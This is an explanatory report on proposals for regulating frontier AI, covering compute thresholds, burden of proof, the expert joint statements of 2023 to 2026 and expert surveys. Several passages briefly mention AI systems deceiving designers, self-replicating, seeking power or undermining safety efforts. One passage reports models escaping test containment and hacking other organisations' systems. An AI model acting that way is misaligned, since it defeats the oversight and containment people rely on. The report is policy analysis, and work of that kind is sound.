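# Expert agreement on regulating frontier AI: tracking powerful systems, proof of safety and international enforcement

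## The regulatory problem and the terms used to discuss it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software or answering questions about chemistry, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Few companies can afford to make a frontier model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also explains that governments take an interest because a model that writes working code can help write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack.

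Since 2023, AI researchers have signed joint statements asking governments to track frontier AI models, make developers show that their models are safe, penalise breaches and cooperate on enforcement across borders. Governments that want to act on this advice face a timing problem that Bengio and Clare's team call the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change fast but evidence about harm arrives slowly, so an early rule may turn out useless or harmful, while waiting for more evidence may mean regulating after the damage is done.

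### From training to release

A developer starts by collecting and cleaning an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from that data. In post-training, staff prepare the model for use by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding the outputs they want. The developer then combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, a web search tool and a filter for harmful requests, to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. Deployment puts the system into use, and the developer keeps monitoring and changing it afterwards. These steps often overlap, so the model people are using may differ somewhat from the one a regulator examined a few months earlier.

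Deployment can be external, to customers or the public, or internal. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only inside the company that built it. Staff often work with fewer restrictions than customers do. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research, and an internal system may be able to alter the company's code or launch new training runs. Outsiders see almost none of this. Internal use can be extensive. Kwon and Casper cite a report by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes companies increasingly using their models to automate AI research, with limited external oversight.

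A regulator could step in at any of these points, the earliest being before training. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal that borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, would require a company to get authorisation before any very large training run. The company would describe the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects and its security measures. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the company would plan experiments to meet each one. The company could release the model only after those experiments succeeded.

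European Union law applies at the same early stage but is much less demanding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* ("GPAI" is general-purpose AI), a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching a set amount of training compute, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will. The developer does not have to wait for the Commission's approval.

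Under California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, developers' main public duty is to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). The law defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so internal use alone does not trigger the report. For internal use, large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Their published safety policies must also cover decisions to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensively". A federal bill from the same month, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have enforced its rules only on systems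 released outside the company that developed them.

Before a model is trained, regulators can assess only plans and forecasts. If they wait until release, they can test the model itself, but by then the company may have used it for its own work, and a thief may have copied it. *Certified Safe* recommends regulating at every stage for roughly this reason.

### Thresholds, duties and checks

The debate uses a small vocabulary, and people on different sides mostly share it.

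| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model | A run of 10^26 FLOP performs a hundred trillion trillion operations. |
| Compute threshold | An amount of training compute above which legal duties begin | A developer that expects to pass 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission. |
| Capability threshold | A measured ability above which duties begin | Once tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, its developer must add safeguards before release. |
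| Red line | A behaviour or capability that a system must never have, or a use that nobody may allow | No AI system may copy itself onto outside computers without human permission. |
| Safety framework | A developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold | A company promises to tighten security around any model that passes its hacking test. |
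| Licence | A government permission that a developer needs before it develops or releases a system | A company applies to a regulator before a large training run and waits for the answer. |
| Third-party audit | An examination of a developer's systems and practices by an independent body with access to non-public information | Outside engineers test an unreleased model with its filters off and read the company's safety records. |
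| Incident reporting | A duty to tell an authority about serious failures within a set time | A developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. |
| Verification | The methods by which one country checks that another is keeping an agreement | Inspectors from one country count the AI chips in another's data centres. |

California sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips running continuously would need about twelve days. California also filters by company size, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European threshold for models with "systemic risk", which carry heavier duties, is 10^25. The European Commission's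 *General FAQ* gives 10^23 as the marker for deciding whether something is a general-purpose model at all.

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but compute measures the size of the effort and only indirectly the danger. A capability threshold is closer to what people are worried about, but it requires a test and a decision about where to set the threshold. Under SB 53, the developer defines its own thresholds. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for managing the risks of advanced AI, would have the regulator define them.

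Crossing a capability threshold brings extra duties, and work can continue once the developer meets them, whereas a red line is a prohibition. The terms are not always used this way. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) treats red lines more like thresholds, calling on companies to commit in advance to specific safety measures if they find "red-line capabilities" in their systems.

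### When the tests are inconclusive

In 2025 several companies tested whether new models could meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. The tests could not rule this out. The companies chose to release the models with additional safeguards, according to Bengio and colleagues in the safety report.

If a law had governed that choice, the outcome could have depended on the burden of proof, which determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If the regulator carries the burden, the developer may sell the model until the regulator shows that it does harm, so an inconclusive test doesn't stop sales. If the developer carries the burden, the same inconclusive test keeps the model off the market until the developer can show that it is safe.

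American law applies one rule to new drugs and the other to dietary supplements. Nobody may sell a new drug without an approved application. Under the statute, in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the government must refuse approval if tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they "do not show that such drug is safe" for its proposed use, or if there is insufficient information. The US Food and Drug Administration has no authority to approve dietary supplements before sale, according to its *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements*. Makers generally do not have to give the agency their safety evidence. Under the provision in OpenJurist's *21 USC 342*, if the government goes to court to show that a supplement is adulterated, which in law includes being unsafe, it must prove every element of the case.

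The drug rule was a response to a disaster in 1937, when an American company sold a liquid antibiotic after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* recounts that the FDA then had only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. Amendments in 1962 gave it 180 days and brought in clinical trials for safety and effectiveness.

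Drug law, which people hold up as a model for AI, also has different rules for selling a drug and testing it on people. The government must approve a drug before it can be sold, but a trial may begin 30 days after the sponsor submits its safety information unless the government intervenes. Anyone who wants to copy this approach for AI has to say whether internal use of a system by thousands of employees counts as testing or as sale.

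The supplement rule can leave a harmful product on sale while the government builds its case, and the drug rule can keep people waiting for a product that would have helped them. The choice between the rules matters more when tests are often inconclusive, as they usually are for frontier models. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors write that current evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. They would therefore put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks stay within stated limits in a stated setting.

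The effect of requiring developers to prove safety depends on those "stated limits". Demanding zero risk amounts to a ban, while accepting any plausible memo makes the requirement a formality. Two people who both support requiring proof of safety can therefore have very different laws in mind.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* if it applies before harm occurs and *ex post* if it applies afterwards. Licences and required tests are *ex ante*, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, adds safety cases and a duty to buy insurance to this group. Liability, which lets injured people recover damages, is *ex post*, as are fines that follow an accident.

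The case for acting early is strongest when the harm cannot be undone. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A court can award compensation afterward, but it cannot bring back the dead, and the company may be unable to pay. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) collects further arguments from legal scholars, including that AI harms may be latent, which leaves nothing yet to sue over, and that rules made in advance can influence how developers design systems.

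However, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that some harms appear only once people use a system in the real world, and that even a sophisticated list of risks will miss them. Licensing tests can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. This seems to me a good reason to have liability as well as licensing, but a much weaker reason to have liability alone.

Measures that act before harm and those that act after it overlap somewhat. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, so liability has some effect before any harm occurs. California can penalise a developer for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk before anyone gets hurt. Incident reporting follows a failure, but is mainly used to prevent another.

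### Three levels of agreement

People can agree about AI policy on three levels: its goals, the measures that would meet them, and who should enforce those measures. Nearly everyone agrees that AI should not help terrorists make a pathogen. Fewer agree that the way to prevent this is licensing rather than published test results or liability. Among those who want licensing, some would trust a national regulator to run it, and others would want an international body because they expect companies to move to the most lenient country.

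Expert publications on frontier AI differ in whether they recommend policy. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no specific policy recommendations. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* has 25 authors, who agreed on measures including audits, incident reporting and safety cases, but its abstract acknowledges a lack of consensus about how the risks arise and how to manage them.

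People can widely support a measure and still disagree about how to enforce it. California's SB 53 requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline. SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard instead of its own. An expert who signs a statement supporting "mandatory incident reporting" might prefer either state's version, a single federal rule, or reports to an international body.

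## What experts have jointly asked for, 2023 to 2026

Between March 2023 and October 2026, groups of AI researchers, often joined by economists, lawyers and former politicians, published ten major joint texts on how to control advanced AI, not counting a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Some signatories wanted developers to satisfy a regulator before releasing their most capable models, while others asked only for work on ways to slow AI development, in case anyone later decides to do so.

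### From the pause letter to the Beijing red lines

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

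"Beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. The letter's footnote cites as precedent a much weaker standard, an OECD principle that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". For example, most cars pose no unreasonable safety risk, but few people would call driving safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter also doesn't specify who would decide whether a system is safe enough. It calls for independent experts to audit the protocols, but it would not require developers to satisfy a regulator.

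The labs did not pause, but several of the letter's longer-term proposals reappear in later texts. These include new regulatory authorities, "oversight and tracking" of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing, and liability for harm that AI causes. The letter does not mention fines or an international body.

Seven months later a smaller group began meeting in person at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China, North America, Europe and elsewhere. Four people convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

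At its October 2023 meeting near Oxford, IDAIS (2023) recommended mandatory registration for anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a capability threshold, including open-source copies. Governments would monitor large data centres, track incidents and require third-party audits. The burden of proof would fall on developers, who would have to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross red lines, both before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training.

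The Oxford signatories wanted any system that crossed a red line to be terminated immediately, "including all copies". That is feasible while a model is only on one company's servers. Once thousands of people have downloaded it, a government has no obvious way to find every copy. The signatories asked governments to cooperate on building that ability but did not describe how.

The Oxford group did not specify the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting in Beijing that March, lists five. An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses. It should not unduly increase its own power, or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. Finally, it should not be able to consistently mislead its designers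 or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

Whoever writes the test must still decide what words such as "unduly" mean. A later blog post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, asks whether giving a persuasive answer, or acquiring extra computing power to finish a harmless task, would count as power-seeking. The post considers self-replication easier to define because it involves identifiable actions.

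The Beijing signatories again put the onus on developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate" compliance through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. To put pressure on countries, they also added an international audit that would check whether each country's AI rules met a global standard. Access to global markets would depend on the result. A company could then gain little by moving to a country with lax rules, because it would have trouble selling anywhere else.

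### The *Science* paper

Bengio and colleagues made the fullest case for regulation in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. The paper's 25 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, as well as Yao, Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

They begin their regulatory programme with what they call government insight. Developers would have to register key information about frontier systems and their training data throughout each system's life, and to report incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers. Regulators would monitor model development and the use of supercomputers. External auditors would get on-site access from the start of development, and could examine a model's internal workings ("white-box" access) and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning matters because a model that refuses to help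 make a pathogen may still be capable of it, and a little extra training can remove the refusal. An auditor who could only type questions into the finished product might never discover this.

The proposal would then require developers to make a safety case. They would identify the hazards, describe the safeguards, show that the system will not cross certain red lines and model what could happen. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, employ experts and auditors to assess the case, and run their own tests. Companies in aviation, medical devices and defence software already make safety cases.

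Developers would get this job partly because they know their own systems, whereas the authors doubt that governments can quickly acquire the expertise to evaluate them. But developers also have the most to gain from concluding that their models are safe, so someone outside the company has to be able to spot a bad argument, which takes much of the same expertise. The authors propose using independent auditors and holding developers liable for false safety claims.

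More generally, they would make developers and owners of frontier systems liable for harms that those companies could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. These include harms that foreseeably follow from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour nobody can predict, so a company could not defend itself by saying it didn't know what the model would do.

The strongest powers are for "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as autonomous ones that could evade human control. Governments "must be prepared" to license their development, restrict their autonomy in important social roles, halt development or deployment if worrying capabilities appear, and require security that can withstand state-backed hackers. The authors want governments to build the capacity for all this now, but they do not call for immediate licensing of every frontier model.

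The authors propose policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". A legislature would agree in advance on the milestones and the requirements each one triggers. If AI advanced quickly, strict requirements would take effect without a new law, and if progress slowed, they would relax. People who disagree about the speed of AI could therefore support the same bill, because those who think dangerous systems are decades away would expect its strictest provisions to go unused.

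Somebody has to notice when AI reaches a milestone, which is difficult because tests can miss dangerous capabilities. The paper therefore recommends large safety margins, which means the rules would sometimes restrict harmless models. It does not set the milestones or estimate how often harmless models would be restricted.

It also gives little detail on enforcement. It calls for risk assessments with "enforceable consequences" but specifies no fines, and it supports international governance without designing an institution. It aims to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from undue bureaucracy.

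The abstract calls this a "short consensus paper", but the consensus is among its authors, who acknowledge that there is no wider consensus on how to manage the risks. The paper is therefore good evidence of what a distinguished group wanted in 2024, but it cannot show that AI researchers in general wanted the same.

### Venice and Shanghai

In September 2024, IDAIS participants met in Venice and called for stronger proof of safety. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) defines a safety case as a quantitative analysis that "would convince the scientific community" that a system's design is safe. The *Science* paper had asked for a structured argument with falsifiable claims, which need not be quantitative or persuade a whole profession. The Venice requirement would apply only above "early-warning thresholds", meaning capability levels at which a model may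 be close to a red line. Above those thresholds, states "could require" independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment, which would in effect be a licence.

The Venice statement also includes "penalty mechanisms", mainly between countries. An international body would set standards, and states that failed to apply them might lose access to markets. The statement does not propose a scale of fines for companies. The signatories also wanted governments and philanthropists to fund research on verification, including software audit trails and mechanisms built into AI chips, so that countries could eventually check one another's claims.

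The next dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on deception by AI systems. According to IDAIS, the participants called for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring before and after deployment, research on systems that are safe by design, and verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from an organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, notes a change of tone from earlier IDAIS statements, which had treated the risks as largely in the future. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' safety efforts and had shown a tendency to do so.

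### The red lines call and its deadline

A much broader group launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, around the time of the UN General Assembly. It had more than 200 prominent signatories at launch and later more than 300, including 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

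The call does not list any red lines. In the FAQ on the campaign's website, the organisers give examples, such as a ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions, but explain that the campaign does not endorse any specific ones. They also describe national regulators that would license advanced systems and impose severe penalties, and an international inspectorate similar to the one for nuclear energy. They warn that the FAQ may not reflect every signatory's views. A Nobel laureate who signed the call has endorsed international red lines and a deadline, but not necessarily licensing. The blog post on the OECD's site puts the burden of proof on developers, but the call does not.

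Governments had not reached the agreement by early December 2026. In September, Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still asking countries to agree on red lines. Two weeks later, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported an appeal for countries to establish safeguards by late 2027, which implies that these did not yet exist.

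The organisers had also described a more modest outcome for 2026. Either the General Assembly would consider a resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries would issue a ministerial statement launching treaty talks. With less than four weeks left, even this looked unlikely. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, a news report on the launch, had predicted that the call would change little, largely because of American opposition. The missed deadline is evidence about what governments will accept, but very weak evidence about what experts believe.

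The campaign did find some common ground. The organisers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six dangers came up at every one:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive hacking
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

People can agree on a list of dangers more easily than on where to draw each line, and the participants had chosen to attend a workshop about red lines.

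### Three texts from 2026

The fifth IDAIS meeting took place in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names all four founders among the signatories. The signatories warned that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to set capability thresholds together, according to the full text in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). A model that reached a threshold would be tested before deployment, and its developer would delay the release if necessary. A "legal compact" would make this binding. The signatories thought delay was especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall.

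The London statement asks the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models, so that important judgements "are not left to developers alone". It does not say that developers must prove safety. That omission may not be a change of mind, because the signatories describe their measures on hacking as illustrative. Still, a law based only on the London statement could leave the regulator having to show that a model is dangerous.

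*Pacing the Frontier* came out in July 2026 with the signatures of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories said that companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

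The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it. They proposed no registration, safety cases or penalties. Some wanted more. In personal comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. The statement is valuable evidence because the signatories see unreleased systems and work for companies that might lose money in a slowdown. However, it was easy to sign because it imposes no duty on their employers.

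In October 2026, after AI models had escaped poorly isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). (The Beijing signatories had put damaging autonomous cyberattacks among their red lines two and a half years earlier.) The scientists recommended that organisations working with models capable of hacking immediately adopt strong containment, initially keeping the models disconnected from the internet. They also proposed an international body to standardise best practices for alignment and for forms of containment that allow a model some outside access, and to record containment failures. Organisations would have to report these failures to the body, which would eventually publish them.

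The letter that Reuters reported under the headline *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) does not give the body any power to enforce its standards. It contains no inspections, fines or licences, and the nearest thing to a legal duty is that organisations "must" report incidents. The International Organization for Standardization also writes standards without the power to enforce them. The story's first paragraph is closer to the letter, describing a body that would "oversee" containment standards and incident reporting. But Reuters also attributes to the letter an argument that voluntary industry commitments are not enough. The letter does not make that argument, though many of the signatories may well believe it.

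Reuters noted that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and regards the recent incidents as mainly engineering failures. The signatories allow for that view, writing that the incidents can be seen as evidence for the importance of alignment or as an irresponsible lapse in ordinary security practice. They ask for work on both alignment and security.

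### Which texts ask for what

The table lists the four recommendations people usually attribute to these texts. "Absent" means the signatories did not ask for the measure in that text, though they may still support it.

| Text | Tracking of frontier AI | Proof by developers | Penalties | International enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Yes, of systems and large pools of computing power | Partly: a very high standard, but no regulator to satisfy | Liability only | Absent |
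| IDAIS, Oxford, October 2023 | Yes, by registration and monitoring of data centres | Yes, to regulators' satisfaction | Forced shutdown; fines and liability absent | Partly: a coordination process |
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Yes, including training runs | Yes | Loss of market access; fines and liability absent | Yes, through an international audit of national rules |
| Bengio and colleagues, May 2024 | Yes, throughout a system's life | Yes, through safety cases | Liability and unspecified "consequences"; fines absent | Partly: a general call with no mechanism |
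| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | Yes, by registration | Yes, through quantitative safety cases | Yes, mainly between countries; fines absent | Yes, through market access and verification |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | Absent from the organisers' summary | Yes, through mandatory safety assurance | Absent from the organisers' summary | Partly: a body for standards and verification |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent, apart from "enforcement mechanisms" | Yes, with no mechanism described |
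| IDAIS, London, April 2026 | Partly: governments test models for dangerous capabilities | Absent | Absent for developers | Partly: a "legal compact" of unstated scope |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Absent, though it mentions existing monitoring | Absent | Absent | Partly: tools that a later agreement could use |
| *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, October 2026 | Partly: of containment failures | Absent | Absent | Absent: the body sets standards and keeps records |

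Only the Beijing and Venice statements contain all four in reasonably definite form, and even there the penalty is exclusion from markets. None of the ten texts proposes a specific fine. Penalties for companies are the least developed part of the programme, although a duty to register or prove safety has little effect if companies can ignore it without penalty.

Signatories tend to ask for less in the texts with the broadest support. A few dozen people who spend several days together can agree on quantitative safety cases, but a statement that more than a thousand employees of rival companies will sign has to leave out almost everything they might disagree about.

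The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and the preliminary report that the UN's scientific panel on AI published in July 2026 do not belong in the table, because they are scientific assessments and recommend no policies. A reader can accept every finding in both and still oppose licensing, perhaps because it would cost too much or protect large companies from competition. An expert's work on either report should therefore not be counted as support for regulation.

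### The same names

Bengio signed all of the ten texts except *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by company employees. The other signature lists, including the one in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, show that Russell signed at least eight, Yao and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield at least seven each, and Hinton at least six. At least eight of the 25 *Science* authors have also signed an IDAIS statement.

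The signatories overlap most on the strongest demands. Five texts ask developers to demonstrate safety, and Bengio, Russell, Yao and Hadfield signed all five. The Oxford and Beijing statements and the *Science* paper also all ask developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The five texts are better evidence that one group restated a settled position over almost two years than that five separate groups reached the same conclusion.

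Citations can inflate the count further. The red lines campaign in effect cites its own supporters when it lists the Beijing statement under "Scientific Consensus", because Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Russell signed both that statement and the campaign's call.

Repeated agreement among the same experts has some value, but new signatories add more. The Chinese and Western members of IDAIS kept agreeing through three years of rivalry between their governments, and they endorsed specific measures, which is riskier than endorsing "responsible AI". The October 2026 letter added many security specialists who are on none of the IDAIS lists from 2023 to 2025, such as the cryptographer Dan Boneh and the privacy researcher Lorrie Cranor. *Pacing the Frontier* added hundreds of company staff, although a few of its signatories had signed or co-written earlier texts. Jakub Pachocki and Wojciech Zaremba had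 signed the red lines call, Anca Dragan had co-written the *Science* paper, and Dawn Song had done both. The two texts with the most new names are also two of the most modest, and neither calls for developers to prove that their systems are safe.

The number of signatures on a letter is a poor guide to expert opinion. The pause letter has 31,810, according to the Future of Life Institute, but any visitor to its web page can add one. The October letter's 420 signatories are far more expert as a group, but nobody has published how many scientists read the letter and decided not to sign, so we don't know what share of them signed.

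## What surveys of experts show about agreement

Unlike an open letter, a survey can record disagreement, and its organisers know how many invitees did not reply. Four surveys since 2023 are relevant to regulating frontier AI. Experts in the first three mostly agreed that developers should assess risks, let outsiders examine their models and report failures. It is much harder to tell whether they want the law to require any of this, because the organisers rarely asked.

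### Fifty statements about AI labs

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey in spring 2023, and 51 (55%) responded. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The "AGI labs" in the survey were companies trying to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Microsoft and Meta.

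Respondents rated 50 statements about what these labs should do on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or answered "I don't know". The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement. For the average statement, 85% of respondents agreed and fewer than 5% disagreed. For seven statements, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed.

These are the results for some of the statements closest to the proposals in the joint texts. The remaining respondents were neutral or unsure.

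| AGI labs should... | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models | 50 of 51 | 1 |
| report accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs | 49 of 51 | 1 |
| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 47 of 51 | 2 |
| not open-source powerful models unless they can demonstrate that this is safe enough | 43 of 51 | 7 |
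| register large training runs with a state actor | 40 of 51 | 5 |
| notify a state actor before deploying powerful models | 37 of 51 | 5 |

Nearly everyone wanted labs to report an accident to the government, but only 73% wanted them to report a powerful model before release. The organisers speculate that respondents hesitated over registration because the statement did not specify which state actor would keep the register. Only the statement on open-sourcing explicitly puts the burden of proof on developers, and no statement in the survey had more opponents. It also does not specify whom the developer would have to convince.

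### The people who did not reply

Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied, and 50 of those (98%) favoured third-party audits. If the 51 were a random sample from a large population, the share of that population in favour would be between about 90% and just under 100%, allowing for sampling error.

However, the 51 respondents were not a random sample, because each person invited chose whether to reply. If all 41 non-respondents oppose audits, the 50 who agreed make up 54% of the 92 invited. If the non-respondents split evenly, support is about 77%, and if they all favour audits, it is 99%. This range of 45 percentage points is much wider than the range of about ten points from sampling error.

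The same calculation for registering training runs gives a range of 43% to 88%. Audits therefore have majority support among the invited experts whatever the non-respondents think. Registration would need the support of at least seven of the 41 non-respondents to reach a majority, which seems very likely but not certain.

The extreme cases are unlikely, since people ignore surveys for many reasons, such as being busy. But someone who considers AGI a marketing term has an extra reason to ignore a survey about AGI safety.

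Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues chose the 92 from people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they acknowledge that their list probably favoured experts they already knew. They suggest that later surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The 33 respondents who agreed to be named include Stuart Russell and Gillian Hadfield, who also signed most of the joint statements, so the survey to some extent counted the same people again.

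The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, asked two evaluators to assess the survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both rated it highly, and disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. The *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"* quotes the evaluators' main criticisms. The first asked whether the respondents were disproportionately people "already aligned with AGI safety priorities". The second found it circular that some statements described things labs already did and lab employees then agreed with them.

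The first evaluator also objected that the statements measure agreement in principle and leave out the trade-offs that real rules involve. Respondents can easily agree that labs should commission audits, but fewer might agree that a lab should delay a release by three months for an audit while a competitor launches. All 50 statements also recommend some form of caution or openness, so a respondent who tends to agree with anything reasonable raises every score.

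Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues concede much of this. They suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, though they call this "a feature, not a bug" because others can work out the details of popular ideas later. They did not ask respondents for their reasons. They also did not specify when labs should adopt each practice, so one person may have endorsed audits now while another endorsed them for much more powerful future systems.

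The organisers also concluded that labs need to improve their risk management. In a post, the Unjournal questions how this follows from the results. A survey that finds experts want labs to have a chief risk officer cannot show whether labs manage risk badly without one.

### From "labs should" to "the law should"

A person can believe that every lab should commission audits and still oppose a law requiring them. They might expect the law to entrench a poor auditing method, or doubt that the government could tell a good audit from a bad one.

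Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came at the issue from another direction. They invited 303 experts and got 76 replies, a response rate of 25%. Respondents rated how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk:

- disruption of critical sectors, such as power or digital infrastructure
- harm to democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
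- harmful bias and discrimination

The organisers told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This isolates the value of the measure itself, but it also excludes most of what people dispute about regulation. An expert who thinks regulators are incompetent could still rate audits highly.

Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of respondents thought that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, the best result for any measure. The figures were 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment and 62% to 87% for third-party audits. Respondents also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together, and almost two-thirds included audits. This was a tougher test than the 2023 survey, where respondents could endorse everything.

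Only 32% to 46% of respondents, depending on the risk, thought that registering large training runs would reduce a given risk, although 78% of the 2023 respondents wanted labs to register them. These were different people answering different questions, and the two results are compatible. Registration does not itself make a model safer, but regulators can use it to decide what to inspect. An expert could reasonably doubt that it reduces risk directly and still want it as a basis for other rules.

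"Intolerable risk thresholds", limits set by a third party that would force a company to halt immediately, got between 51% and 78%. Sharing safety cases with a regulator got between 50% and 67%. The second result is hard to interpret because the published list of measures gives "sharing safety cases" the same description, word for word, as a measure about disclosing how a company makes major decisions. Sharing a safety case is also a weaker duty than having to persuade the regulator with it.

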